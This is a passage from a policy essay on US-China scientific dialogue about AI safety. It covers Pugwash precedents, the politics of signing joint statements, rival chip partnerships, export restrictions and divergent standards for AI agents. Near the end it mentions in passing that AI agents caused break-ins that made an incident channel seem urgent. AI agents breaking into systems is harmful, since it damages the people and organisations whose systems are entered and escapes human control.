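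### Signs of harm

There is also little evidence that thin agreement has done harm. Guest and colleagues listed three dangers, and false reassurance is not among them. They worried that talk of powerful AI would make participants want to build it faster, that technical secrets would leak, and that safety advocates would lose influence by meeting a rival's scientists. Pugwash suffered from the last of these. American critics distrusted it partly because its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman they considered soft on communism, and President Johnson's administration kept its distance for fear of political attack.

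American scientists who sign with Chinese colleagues could face the same suspicion now. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, defends dialogue with Beijing but rejects what he calls "a globalist scheme of control". Many of the joint documents ask for international bodies and enforced rules, which he might well see that way. The documents' thinness gives signers some protection, since it is harder to accuse someone of surrendering American power by signing a research agenda.

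The American government doesn't seem to use scientific dialogue as cover for inaction either, mainly because it opposes binding rules in public and has no need to use a statement from Venice as cover. Tanner and colleagues explain that its June 2026 order on frontier models sets up voluntary access for officials before release and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The suspicion fits China's diplomacy slightly better. Speakers at the July meeting described the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as more about optics than clear commitments. But that too is an agreement between governments, and the scientists' texts did not create it.

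The idea that easy statements have replaced harder talks fits the dates better, since the statements multiplied during the two years without official dialogue. But that gap has more obvious causes. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier attempts at dialogue turned into airings of grievances or collapsed over unrelated matters. Before the September summit, he judged that trust remained low on both sides.

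Tanner and colleagues found the same distrust in the two governments' rival projects. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by June 2026. The Shanghai organisation has no Western members. Several participants in the July meeting feared that the two together would strengthen the view that countries must choose a side. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the American Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Any trust the scientists have built has not persuaded either government to give up an advantage.

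Participants in July also thought that the two countries might split over technical standards for AI agents. Agents caused the break-ins that made an incident channel seem urgent. If American and Chinese agents keep different kinds of records and identify themselves differently, an official using the channel may be unable to establish whose agent was responsible.
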